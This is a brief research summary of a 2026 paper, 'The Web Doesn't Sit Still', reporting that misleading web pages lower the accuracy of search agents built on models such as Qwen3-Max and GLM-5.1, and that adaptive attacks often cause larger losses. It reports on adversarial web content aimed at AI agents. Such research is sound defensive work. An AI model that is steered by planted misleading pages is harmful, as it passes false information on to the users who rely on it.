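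Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* that misleading pages still reduce the accuracy of search agents built on recent models such as Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1. The loss was often larger when the attack adapted to the agents' defences.
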